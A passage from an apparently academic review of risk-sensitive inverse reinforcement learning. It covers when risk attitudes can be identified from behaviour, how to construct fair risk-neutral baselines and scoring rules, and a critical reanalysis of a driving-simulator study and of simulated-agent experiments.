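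For example, let p be the probability of losing the gamble between 0 and 4. Under CVaR at level 0.8, the gamble's assessed cost is 4p/0.8 = 5p for p up to 0.8. A risk-neutral agent for whom losing costs 5 assesses it the same way. An analyst who has to infer the cost of losing therefore can't tell the two agents apart by varying p from 0 to 0.8. Their assessments differ only when p is above 0.8. If losing is certain, the CVaR agent assesses the gamble at 4 and the risk-neutral agent at 5.

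With a fixed deadline, one environment can be enough. Cao and colleagues assume that the cost does not change over time and that the analyst knows the cost of each final state. The expert's last decision then reveals differences between immediate costs, and earlier decisions reveal how the expert values the future. The theorem has two conditions:

1. After a given number of steps, the expert could be in any state.
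2. Different sequences of actions lead the expert to spend time in the states in sufficiently varied proportions. Formally, the vectors of expected discounted time in each state must include n linearly independent ones.

The cost is then unique up to a constant, if it exists. The extra cost due to risk usually changes as the deadline approaches, so a cost that doesn't change over time normally can't account for it. Such data can therefore show that the expert is not risk-neutral.

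All these results assume that the cost depends only on the current state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, the analyst can add the realised value of γh(s′) − h(s) to the cost instead of its expected value. With the same discount factor, the added terms cancel under any transition probabilities. They also cancel for a risk-sensitive agent if the risk measure applies to the total cost, including these terms. Changing only the transition probabilities therefore cannot determine h.

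### Designing the questions

An analyst who controls the environment can choose situations that separate particular explanations of the agent's behaviour. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) studies an agent whose cost function and risk measure are unknown. The risk measure is a weighted average of CVaR at different levels. In the long-run version, the agent also has an unknown discount factor and applies the risk measure at every stage. The analyst sets the transition probabilities, observes the agent's best actions, and then designs the next question.

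They prove that for any two different candidates, there is an environment in which no action or policy is optimal for both. The theorem assumes that:

- there are at least three states and two actions;
- each candidate cost function gives every state a different cost, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1;
- no candidate puts unlimited weight on the very worst outcomes.

The third state is essential because, if only two costs are possible, every agent of this type minimises the probability of the higher one, so its risk measure cannot be inferred from its choices. With a third cost, a single choice can narrow down the risk measure. Suppose option A costs 2 with probability 0.8, option B costs 4 with probability 0.3, and both otherwise cost nothing. An agent using CVaR prefers B if its level is above 0.6 and A if it is below.

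Even random questions are enough to identify the true candidate if the analyst starts with a finite list that includes it. Cheng and colleagues give each candidate a weight that shrinks exponentially with the agent's total regret, which is how much worse the agent's answers are than the best available ones if that candidate is true. As the number of questions grows, the weight concentrates entirely on the true candidate with probability one. In their simulations, this happened much faster with carefully designed questions than with random ones.

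The proofs assume that the agent makes no mistakes and accepts the probabilities in each question. They therefore separate costs, discounting and attitudes to known risk, but do not address noise or mistaken beliefs. The risk measures they use are law-invariant and so cannot represent the preference in Ellsberg's example for an urn with known odds.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent risk attitude by a utility function of the total reward. They assume that the analyst already knows the reward and that the expert is optimal. Even then, demonstrations from one environment do not identify the utility function. They construct a case in which two utility functions explain the same demonstrations but have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities change, and a similar case in which the rewards change.

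The utility function becomes unique if the analyst sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible starting state, transition rule and reward function. This result requires at least three states, two actions and two steps. Observing all these policies is a strong requirement, and the result shows only that enough variation exists in principle to identify the utility. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the reward and the utility together for future work.

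Their model also predicts that people's choices can depend on what they have already earned. Someone might take a sure €50 over a gamble for €150 when they have earned nothing, but gamble in the same situation when they have already earned €1,000. In a five-step task, 10 of the 15 lab members they asked made choices that depended on their earnings so far. Neither a risk-neutral cost nor a nested risk measure can explain this if the state leaves out past earnings. The sample is small, but such choices are direct evidence about how people evaluate risk over time.

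### When a wrong model is harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how far an expert can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three standard models, in which the expert acts optimally, maximises causal entropy, or makes Boltzmann choices over an optimal agent's costs-to-go.

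If a risk-neutral expert has β = 2 and the analyst assumes β = 1, the inferred costs are twice the true costs but still rank all policies correctly in every environment. By contrast, if the expert is risk-averse and the analyst assumes risk neutrality, the inferred costs include the effect of risk aversion and can rank policies incorrectly when the transition probabilities change. A wrong assumption about the expert's beliefs causes the same kind of error.

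Learning the model of behaviour from the same data does not automatically solve this. The paper cites a theoretical analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which found that methods that learn the reward and the behavioural model together, favouring the simplest combination, always admit degenerate solutions. For instance, an agent who avoids high costs behaves exactly like one who seeks high costs when the sign of every cost is reversed. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

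When several explanations still fit the data, the analyst can measure how much the ambiguity matters. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data, and reporting that loss. The same reasoning applies to the two agents who both take the gamble between 0 and 4 with probability 0.269. They take the gamble between 1.5 and 2.5 with probabilities 0.269 and 0.378, so the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 0.323, which is within 0.055 of both.

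### When more risk aversion means more gambling

In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) identify a further problem with combining Boltzmann choice and risk aversion. If we apply the Boltzmann formula to expected utilities, a more risk-averse person can be more likely to take the riskier option.

Suppose a person starts with 5 units of money, so costs of 0, 1 and 4 leave 5, 4 and 1. A standard utility function for an amount m is (1 − exp(−λm))/λ, where a larger λ means more risk aversion. As λ grows, the three utilities and the differences between them shrink towards zero, so with β fixed the choice becomes almost random.

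The recursion with entropic risk applies the Boltzmann formula to a certainty equivalent instead. With β = 1, the probability of taking the gamble between 0 and 4 over the safe cost of 1 is:

| λ | Boltzmann choice over expected utility | Boltzmann choice over entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.397 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.492 | 0.066 |

In a 2015 working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem eventually arises for every pair of gambles that people rank differently according to their risk aversion, under the two most common families of utility functions. The problem also affects estimates. In data from 253 Danish adults, the Boltzmann model gave an average risk-aversion coefficient of 0.661, while a model that puts the randomness in the person's risk aversion gave 0.752. For the most risk-averse fifth, the estimates were 1.465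 and 1.869. A later comment, *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model. A comment on Apesteguia and Ballester (2018)*, defends the approach that Apesteguia and Ballester criticise.

We can use their general condition to check whether a risk measure has the same problem. With β fixed, the probability of choosing the riskier option falls steadily as risk aversion increases only if the difference between that option's assessed cost and the safer option's keeps rising. When the safer option is a sure cost, this always holds for entropic risk and CVaR, because the sure cost stays the same while the gamble's assessed cost never falls.

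It can fail when both options are uncertain. Apesteguia and Ballester prove this for certainty equivalents when the two gambles have the same worst outcome. They do not consider CVaR, but it fails too. Compare a wide gamble, which costs 0 or 4 at even odds, with a narrow one, which costs 2.5 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2. With β = 1:

| CVaR level | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble | Probability of the wide gamble |
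|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 0.289 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.378 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 |

Below a level of 0.5, only the narrow gamble's assessed cost can still rise, so the agent takes the wide gamble more often as it becomes more cautious. Under entropic risk, the probability of taking the wide gamble similarly falls from 0.690 at λ = 0 to 0.409 at λ = 2, then rises to 0.454 at λ = 5.

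An analyst could not determine the CVaR level from this choice alone, because levels of 0.3 and about 0.57 both give a probability of 0.378. At a level of 0.2 or below, the agent would also look exactly like one who chooses at random. Adding choices against sure costs would resolve both ambiguities.

Another remedy is to fix the CVaR level and estimate how much weight the agent puts on it, using the risk measure

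(1 − κ) E[Z] + κ CVaR(Z),

where κ is between 0 and 1. The difference between two assessed costs is then a straight line in κ, so the choice probability can move in only one direction. Apesteguia and Ballester use the same reasoning to show that the mean-plus-variance rule is free of the problem, although that rule fails monotonicity in the costs themselves. The κ measure is coherent, so it avoids both defects.

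## When is the risk-neutral model a fair baseline?

When a risk-sensitive model beats the risk-neutral one, a researcher needs a different baseline for each claim they may want to make: that the risk-sensitive model predicts better, that it does so because the expert is sensitive to risk, or that its inferred costs will transfer better to new conditions.

| Claim | Baseline | Where to score the models |
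|---|---|---|
| The model predicts better | The most accurate rival available, whatever its form | New data from the same environment |
| Attitude to risk is the reason | A neutral model that differs only in its risk measure, then neutral models that allow for noise and mistaken beliefs | New data in which odds and stakes vary |
| Its costs carry over better | A neutral model with the same freedom to fit its costs | A changed environment |

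For a claim about prediction, the baseline does not have to describe the expert's preferences correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use inaccurate inferred preferences if they help. The baseline does not have to infer preferences at all. Rawat and Rust describe "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour without assuming that people are rational. These can even predict the effects of some policy changes if past policies varied enough.

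Testing a claim about costs requires a situation in which the risk measure has no effect, such as one with no uncertainty. The two models of the van driver from earlier fit the same trips equally well but predict different behaviour on dry days, and about 25 dry-day trips would usually be enough to show which model has the better costs.

### Matching everything except the risk measure

The claim about cause is the hardest to support, and IRL has no agreed standard for testing it. Experiments and simulations on risky choice support fitting the noise and scoring on unseen data, two of the conditions below. Statistical theory supports the choice of score. The other conditions, and the sequence of baselines that follows them, rest on arguments from the structure of the models, and no experiment has tested them.

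The risk-neutral baseline should be the causal maximum-entropy model, because the trajectory-level model is risk-seeking when transitions are random. If a risk-sensitive model fits the expert's behaviour better than the trajectory-level model does, this may show only that the expert is not risk-seeking.

Both models need to be fitted to the same decision problem, with the same features, actions, horizon and re-planning schedule. A model that plans only one stage ahead will not account for a danger two stages away, and this can be mistaken for tolerance of risk. The number of available actions also affects the score directly. A uniform random guess among 15 control sequences gives a log loss of 2.71, compared with 1.61 for a guess among 5, so a model with fewer actions can score better without describing the driver's behaviour any more accurately.

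The risk-sensitive family should nest the risk-neutral model exactly, by including the expectation under the true probabilities as a special case. The risk-sensitive model can then always fit the training data at least as well as the neutral one, and if it fits worse, the optimiser has failed. The envelope that Singh and colleagues fitted to their drivers meets this condition, but it can also shrink to a single wrong distribution. Nesting therefore does not isolate risk attitude, because a better fit could also come from drivers misjudging the probabilities.

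Nesting also affects significance tests. The neutral model is CVaR at level 1, the highest level allowed. If the expert is risk-neutral, the best-fitting level will therefore be exactly 1 in about half of large samples, with no improvement in fit. This lowers the 5% threshold for twice the gain in log-likelihood from the usual 3.84 to 2.71. With entropic risk, λ can take either sign, so the usual threshold applies. For two models that do not nest, such as CVaR with the true probabilities and a neutral model with fitted ones, Vuong (1989) provides a different likelihood-ratio test.

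Both models should get the same number of starting points, settings and hours of tuning. If an analyst tries ten equally good settings of one model and only one of the other, and the scores vary independently by chance, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations higher. Choosing settings on separate validation data removes this bias, but the model that received more tuning may still have a real advantage unrelated to risk.

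### Fitting the noise

The inverse temperature β needs to be fitted separately for each model and each person, because inconsistent choices can look like risk aversion. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) showed this in a large sample of Danish adults in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the riskier one becoming more attractive each time.

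In a 2013 working-paper version, Andersson and colleagues explain the bias using the example of a risk-neutral person who, on their first list, chooses the safer lottery twice and then switches to the riskier one. Someone with the same preferences who picks at random a fraction e of the time will choose the safer lottery 2 + 3e times on average, because there are eight opportunities to err towards safety and two to err towards risk. On their second list the switch comes later, so errors make a moderately risk-averse person look less risk-averse.

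People who scored higher on a reasoning test appeared less risk-averse on the first list and more risk-averse on the second. Both correlations were weak (−0.07 and 0.11) but statistically significant. Their opposite signs suggest that test scores were related to noise in people's choices and not to their preferences. When Andersson and colleagues combined the two lists and let the amount of noise vary between people, higher scores went with less noise and were no longer significantly related to risk aversion.

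Fitting β may not be enough if the model has the wrong kind of noise. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, simulated people who made response errors and whose attitude to risk also fluctuated between choices. They fitted a model that allowed only for response errors. People who were risk-neutral on average came out as risk-averse, and so did some who were mildly risk-seeking. Highly risk-averse people came out as less risk-averse than they were. The estimates were close to the true values when the fitted model included both sources of noise.

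An IRL analyst can run a similar check by fitting the risk-neutral model to the real demonstrations, using it to simulate many new sets, and fitting both the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models to each set. The simulated expert is risk-neutral by construction, so the results show how large an advantage the risk-sensitive model gains by chance. Repeating the simulation with fluctuating preferences shows how much a wrong noise model could add to that advantage.

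Repeating the real comparison with another noise rule is also worthwhile. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, combined three noise rules with three models of preference and found that different combinations led to drastically different conclusions about people's attitudes to risk. In their data, the best predictions came from a mixture of two theories with "contextual" noise, which scales with the range of outcomes in each choice. The Boltzmann rule doesn't adjust for this range, so adding a risk measure could improve the fit just by compensating for the missing adjustment.

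### A score that does not reward confidence alone

A model's expected prediction error can fall just because its policy is less random. Singh and colleagues scored each model by the distance between the trajectory it predicts and the one the driver followed, averaged over the model's random choices. With only two options, the equivalent score is the probability that an option drawn from the model differs from the person's choice.

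In the earlier choice between a safe cost of 1 and a gamble between 0 and 4, a risk-neutral person with β = 1 gambles 26.9% of the time.

| Model | Probability of gambling | Expected error | Energy score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, β = 1 (correct) | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.197 | 0.582 |
| CVaR at level 0.5, β = 1 | 0.047 | 0.291 | 0.246 | 0.855 |
| Risk-neutral, β = 3 | 0.047 | 0.291 | 0.246 | 0.855 |
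| Always safe | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | Infinite |

The CVaR model is wrong about this person, yet its expected error is 26% lower than the correct model's. A risk-neutral model with β = 3 achieves the same reduction, so the improvement does not come from modelling risk. Expected error is an average over the options, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, so it is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the option with the smallest error. Here, a model that predicts the person never gambles has the lowest expected error.

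Log loss does not have this flaw, because only the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls any score with this property strictly proper. Such scores still reward sharpness (how concentrated a forecast is), but *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that they combine it with calibration (how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones).

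Log loss ignores distance, which is a drawback for driving data. If the driver's actual trajectory gets a probability of 10%, the loss is the same whether the model puts the other 90% one metre away or twenty. The energy score, which accounts for distance, is the expected error minus half the expected distance between two independent draws from the model. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that the expected error alone would favour a forecast concentrated on one point, and that the subtracted term rewards forecasts that express uncertainty. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) states that the energy score is strictly proper for Euclidean distance. The error that Singh and colleagues report is the first term of an energy score, so anyone with their fitted models could correct it by computing and subtracting the second term.

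A proper score guarantees the right ranking only on average. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) warns that researchers usually evaluate forecasts on few observations, where this guarantee may not help. In the example, the CVaR model would have the lower log loss in about 20% of tests with ten choices, because in those tests the person would gamble at most once. With a hundred choices, the CVaR model would almost never have the lower log loss.

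### Unseen data

A model with more parameters can fit accidents of the training data, so a better fit to that data is only weak evidence for the model. Stahl (2017), in *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*, tested this with an experiment in which 80 people each made 100 choices between lotteries. He compared expected utility with rank-dependent utility, which also lets people give extra weight to good or bad outcomes. Expected utility is not risk-neutral, but it is a special case of rank-dependent utility, just as the risk-neutral model is a special case of a model with a coherent risk measure.

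Stahl fitted both to each person's first 50 choices and used them to forecast the other 50. On the first half, the most flexible rank-dependent version had a total log-likelihood of −1,396, well above expected utility's −1,576. On the second half, expected utility did better, at −1,720 compared with −1,901 for the flexible model.

People may have changed their behaviour halfway through, so Stahl also simulated people whose preferences stayed fixed. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the rank-dependent models still gave worse forecasts. With 25 choices per person, expected utility gave better forecasts even when the simulated people reweighted probabilities, because there were too few data to estimate the weights. He recommends at least 200 choices per person for a rank-dependent model.

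Which model predicts better is a separate question from whether risk aversion caused the expert's behaviour. A risk-neutral model can predict unseen data better than a risk-sensitive one even when the expert is risk-averse, if there are too few demonstrations to estimate the risk measure. The smaller the dataset, the less we can infer about the expert from a risk-sensitive model's failure to beat the baseline.

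Neighbouring segments of one drive resemble each other, so if the analyst splits them at random between training and test sets, a model can score well by memorising the drive. Holding out whole drives avoids this. An analyst with no data to spare for testing can penalise extra parameters instead, but this works poorly for risk envelopes. A simple parameter count penalises every limit in full, even one that never affects the worst case and so adds no flexibility to the model.

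### A sequence of baselines

To find out why a risk-sensitive model predicts better than a risk-neutral one, we can add one kind of freedom at a time and see where the predictions improve. The first model is risk-neutral and uses the true probabilities and a fixed β. The second fits β, and the third also fits the probabilities. The fourth returns to the true probabilities and adds a one-parameter risk measure. The fifth fits a full risk envelope.

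For example, suppose a ball is red or black with equal probability. A person faces three choices equally often, each against a sure cost of 1. The alternatives are a gamble that costs 4 on red, a gamble that costs 4 on black, and a sure cost of 2. The analyst knows the costs. Consider four people, all with β = 2:

- Ann is risk-neutral and knows the odds.
- Ben is risk-neutral but believes that red has a probability of 0.625.
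- Cat knows the odds and uses CVaR at level 0.8.
- Dan is unsure of the odds and guards against any probability of red from 0.5 to 0.75.

The table gives the lowest average log loss that each model can reach with unlimited data.

| Model | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, true probabilities, β = 1 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.385 | 0.399 |
| Neutral, true probabilities, fitted β | 0.365 | 0.414 | 0.257 | 0.292 |
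| Neutral, fitted probabilities and β | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.257 | 0.281 |
| CVaR, true probabilities, fitted level and β | 0.365 | 0.414 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Full envelope, fitted β | 0.365 | 0.379 | 0.249 | 0.274 |

Fitting β tests whether the person is more or less consistent than the analyst assumed. Fitting β accounts for all the improvement for Ann. Even for Cat, who is risk-averse, it accounts for 94% of the difference between the first row and the last. An analyst who compared only those two rows would be right that Cat is risk-averse but would greatly overstate how much this matters for prediction. The part due to risk is so small that detecting it would take about 380 choices.

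The comparison would still be unfair if β were fixed at 1 in both models. Setting the CVaR level to two thirds could then lower Ann's loss from 0.432 to 0.388. Risk aversion would appear to explain why she rarely gambles, but the real reason is that she chooses more consistently than β = 1 implies.

Fitting the probabilities tests whether one mistaken belief explains the behaviour. Such a belief explains Ben's behaviour, because he overestimates the danger of one gamble and underestimates the danger of the other. For the same reason, CVaR with the true probabilities does not help at all. The pattern is the opposite for Cat, who avoids both gambles equally, since no single belief can make both look worse than they are.

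The one-parameter risk measure tests for a general aversion to risk. We should compare it with the neutral model that has the true probabilities and a fitted β, since the two differ only in the risk parameter. If it also does better than the neutral model with fitted probabilities, mistaken beliefs about the probabilities become a less likely explanation. Entropic risk or a weighted average of CVaR and the expectation could replace CVaR here, and repeating the comparisons with more than one measure would show whether the result depends on the measure.

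A full envelope should improve on both intermediate models only if the person's caution is more complicated than either can describe. Dan, for example, guards against red but not black, so neither a single belief nor a symmetrical risk measure describes him. An improvement at this last step suggests ambiguity aversion or a mixture of caution and mistaken belief, but we can't tell which from the improvement alone.

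This sequence looks for one best model per person, but people may not behave the same way in every choice. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, fitted a mixture in which each theory explains a share of the choices, and both shares were substantial. A driver could be cautious near another car and close to risk-neutral on an empty road. Reporting the share of choices each model explains would be more informative than selecting a single model.

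### When the two models must agree

With the same costs and the same β, the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive models make identical predictions when no future outcome is uncertain. Their predictions also match when the uncertainty is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose a van has a 5% chance of a puncture on every route, with the same delay each time. A risk-averse driver gives this risk more weight than a risk-neutral driver does, but adds the same amount to the cost of every route. Both drivers therefore choose each route with the same probability, because Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences in cost.

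The general condition for a fair baseline is that switching from the expectation to the risk measure raises the cost-to-go of every action in a state by the same amount, including any increase due to risk at later stages. Suppose one road at a junction leads to a sure cost of 2 and the other to a gamble with equal odds of costing 0 or 4. Each road's destination is certain, and the driver has no choices to make afterwards. At β = 1, a risk-neutral driver takes the two roads equally often, but a driver who uses CVaR at level 0.8 takes the risky road only 38% of the time.

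Situations with no uncertainty are a useful control because both models should reach the same likelihood when fitted only to them. If the risk-sensitive model still fits better, its advantage must come from the tuning, the optimiser or some other difference in the setup, and the same problem is probably inflating its advantage elsewhere.

### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

A risk-neutral baseline is too weak if it uses probabilities that the expert never knew. Singh and colleagues gave their baseline the true probabilities of the leading car's manoeuvres, but did not tell participants what they were. They acknowledge that the setting could therefore be called ambiguous, or risky once participants had gained some experience. That experience was short. The car made about 40 manoeuvres in one minute, so even a driver who counted perfectly could have seen a manoeuvre with a true probability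 of 0.3 anywhere from about 6 to 18 times. A risk-neutral driver who relied on those counts would depart from the baseline's predictions without being averse to risk or ambiguity.

Beating such a baseline supports the claim about prediction, but supporting the claim about cause requires a risk-neutral model with more realistic beliefs. The analyst could fit the probabilities, as in the sequence above, or compute them from the manoeuvres each driver had seen so far. Computing them adds no free parameters, which helps when there is only a minute of training data.

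A risk-neutral baseline is too strong to test whether risk sensitivity explains the expert's behaviour if its costs are flexible enough to reproduce that behaviour. In a single environment, a neutral model with unrestricted costs will perform as well as the risk-sensitive model, however cautious the expert is. This is a good reason to use the neutral model for predictions in that environment, but it is not evidence that the expert is risk-neutral.

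One solution is to restrict both models to the same few features, although the result depends on whether one of those features resembles a risk penalty. Another is to keep the flexible cost functions and change the outcome probabilities after fitting, because the risk penalty that the risk-neutral model has learned is correct only for the original probabilities.

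## What have comparisons with the risk-neutral benchmark found?

The most direct comparison is the driving study by Singh and colleagues, which fitted a risk-sensitive and a risk-neutral model to the same ten people. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten, by about 11% on average. This is good evidence that it predicts better than that baseline, but weaker evidence that attitude to risk is the reason. The other comparisons mostly use simulated experts, and their baselines often differ from the risk-sensitive method in several ways at once.

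### The driving study

Participants used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow a leading car as closely as possible, both lengthwise and sideways, while staying behind it and avoiding a collision. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or decelerated (probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (probability 0.1). Participants knew the four possible manoeuvres and that their own driving did not affect which one occurred, but they did not know the probabilities.

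Each person had about a minute to get used to the simulator. The next minute of driving supplied the training data and a third minute supplied the test data. The test drive consisted of 51 segments of 1.5 seconds, or about 76 seconds in total.

Singh and colleagues compare a risk-sensitive model, RS-IRL, with a risk-neutral one, RN-IRL. Both use the two-stage model described earlier, with 15 control sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second. The cost is a weighted sum of six features, which penalise getting too close to the leading car, falling behind it, driving at a different speed from it, accelerating jerkily, being laterally out of line with it, and crossing the edge of the road. RS-IRL evaluates each sequence by its highest expected cost over a fitted risk envelope. RN-IRL uses the same recursion with the expected cost under the true probabilities.

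The researchers scored both models on the test segments by expected error, the average distance between the predicted trajectories and the one the driver followed. The table gives the percentage by which RS-IRL reduced this error compared with RN-IRL. The last row is the average over participants.

| Participant | Following distance | Relative speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
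| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Average | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

### Three drivers

Participant 2, one of three drivers whom Singh and colleagues describe in detail, stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car. In the fitted envelope, the probability of deceleration ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, although the true value was 0.3, and the probability of acceleration fell in a low, narrow range. RS-IRL did especially well when the gap fell below four car lengths, where a sudden deceleration could have caused a collision. It gave a probability of about 0.89 to braking, which is what the driver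 did. RN-IRL spread its probability widely, and its most probable trajectories would have closed the gap further.

RN-IRL predicted the driver clearly better than RS-IRL in four segments of the same drive. In one, the driver accelerated harder than RS-IRL predicted. In two others, RS-IRL predicted braking about one stage too early. In the fourth, at the end of the drive, the driver braked harder than RS-IRL predicted. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the envelope and expect more training data to reduce them. They also note that the cars were five or six lengths apart each time, so RS-IRL made its worst errors when there was little danger. This is encouraging for predicting how people drive in dangerous moments, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of a few segments from one driver.

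Participant 5's envelope shows almost the opposite pattern, with deceleration very unlikely and the probability of acceleration uncertain. RS-IRL reduced the lengthwise errors by 13 to 14%. Singh and colleagues describe this driver as averse to ambiguity, and say that uncertainty about acceleration led to several early braking manoeuvres. It is hard to see why it would, because the modelled driver falls behind if the leading car accelerates, which is a reason to speed up. A driver who thinks deceleration is very unlikely is also less cautious than a risk-neutral one about the manoeuvre most likely to cause a collision.

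Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the fitted envelope was narrow and unbiased. The two models predicted this person's following distance and speed about equally well, as they should for a risk-neutral driver.

These envelopes reflect more than attitude to risk. Participant 2's envelope excludes the true probability of deceleration, whereas the envelope of a risk measure such as CVaR always contains the true distribution. At least part of what the model learned about this driver must therefore be something other than attitude to risk, such as a mistaken belief about how often the leading car slowed down.

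### Would different cost weights have been enough?

Singh and colleagues argue that a risk-neutral model cannot make up for its lack of a risk measure by adjusting the cost weights. For participant 2, the risk-neutral model and RS-IRL learned similar weights, yet RS-IRL's predictions were far better. For participant 5, the weights differed a lot, and the improvement required both new weights and a risk measure.

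For participant 2, the weight on getting too close, the penalty most relevant to a collision, nearly doubled from 0.047 in RN-IRL to 0.092 in RS-IRL. The other three weights that the paper reports for this driver are similar under both methods. For participant 5, the weight on getting too close fell from 0.188 in RN-IRL to 0.075 in RS-IRL.

More importantly, the argument shows only that a risk-neutral model with six hand-picked features and the true probabilities could not match RS-IRL. One with fitted probabilities, or with an extra feature that penalises uncertainty, might have done much better. With unrestricted costs, a risk-neutral model could have reproduced RS-IRL's policy exactly in this environment.

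### What else could explain the improvement

The comparison has several strengths. RN-IRL is a special case of RS-IRL, and both models use the same features and control sequences. Singh and colleagues tested them on a new drive, so RS-IRL could not score better merely by overfitting the training data. They also set the planning horizon to two stages because RN-IRL, the baseline, consistently performed better with it.

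The paper gives no confidence intervals, but from the differences between participants we can calculate a rough 95% interval of about 6 to 15% for the average improvement for following distance. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to which ten people took part. However, every participant faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so the interval does not account for how much the result would change with a different sequence.

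RN-IRL's main handicap is that it uses probabilities the participants never saw. The study has no risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities, so we cannot tell how much of RS-IRL's advantage comes from its eight offsets fitting people's beliefs rather than their caution.

Singh and colleagues describe RN-IRL as the standard maximum-entropy model, but it may be unable to adjust how consistently a driver chooses, because in their method the cost weights sum to one and the fitting leaves out β. The paper does not give β's value. (The data and code are public, so others can check what value they used and refit both models.)

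If β was too low for a driver, RS-IRL could compensate by giving more weight to the leading car's deceleration. Suppose two control sequences cost the same unless that car decelerates, in which case one costs D more. At the true deceleration probability of 0.3, their expected costs differ by 0.3D. With an upper limit of 0.85 on that probability, like participant 2's, their assessed costs differ by 0.85D, which has the same effect on this choice as multiplying β by about 2.8.

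Expected error tends to be lower when predictions are more confident, so this change would lower it even if the probabilities became less accurate. In the earlier safe-or-gamble example, that effect lowered the error by 26%, more than any improvement in the driving study. In the description of participant 2's drive, RS-IRL gave braking a probability of 0.89 while RN-IRL spread its probability widely, which suggests that RS-IRL was the more confident model.

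Singh and colleagues say the main risk comes from the leading car's acceleration and deceleration, and describe the sideways improvements as less significant. But the average improvements are almost the same in both directions: 10.6% and 11.4% lengthwise, and 11.0% and 9.8% sideways. This is also consistent with RS-IRL's policy simply being less random, which would reduce all four errors together.

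The sideways improvement may have other causes. Each control sequence includes both pedals and steering, so predicting braking better may also improve predictions of steering. A lane change is also a sideways risk, and RS-IRL can change its probability. Neither fully explains the results for participant 4, whose envelope shows no clear aversion to risk and whose lengthwise predictions barely improved, but whose sideways errors fell by 12.0 and 13.7%. A difference in the fitted cost weights or in how well the optimiser worked is a more likely cause. Sideways errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.42 metres, so a 12% reduction is only 2 to 5 centimetres in a lane 3 metres wide.

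One pattern does favour an explanation based on risk. Singh and colleagues single out participants 2, 5, 6 and 9 as more averse to risk or ambiguity. RS-IRL reduced the error in following distance by 17% on average for these four and by 6% for the other six. Sideways error fell by 13% and 10% respectively, so the groups differ most in following distance, where the main danger lay. But Singh and colleagues chose these four partly because RS-IRL improved predictions most for them, and judged their aversion from the fitted envelopes. An envelope far from the true probabilities will usually produce predictions far from RN-IRL's, whether the cause is caution, a wrong belief or noise. An independent measure of risk aversion, such as a separate set of choices between gambles, would make the pattern more convincing.

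### Simulated experts with known preferences

Ratliff and Mazumdar tested whether their method could recover the behaviour of simulated agents whose attitude to risk was known. The costs were also known, and β was fixed at 4. The agents crossed a grid in which each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. From 1,000 runs per agent, the method learned policies very close to the true ones. The average total variation distance, which is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no actions in common, was below 0.05 for every agent and at most 0.002 for agents with entropic risk.

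One of these agents was risk-neutral, and the method recovered its behaviour too. But Ratliff and Mazumdar did not fit a risk-neutral model to the risk-sensitive agents, so their results do not show how much accuracy an analyst loses by ignoring risk. In their closest test, they assumed the wrong kind of risk preference by fitting an entropic model to 10,000 runs from an agent with a prospect-theory utility. The average distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for a model of the correct type. A risk-neutral model is a limiting case of the entropic one, so it could not have achieved a higher likelihood. The entropic model's most likely path through the grid was still the same as the agent's.

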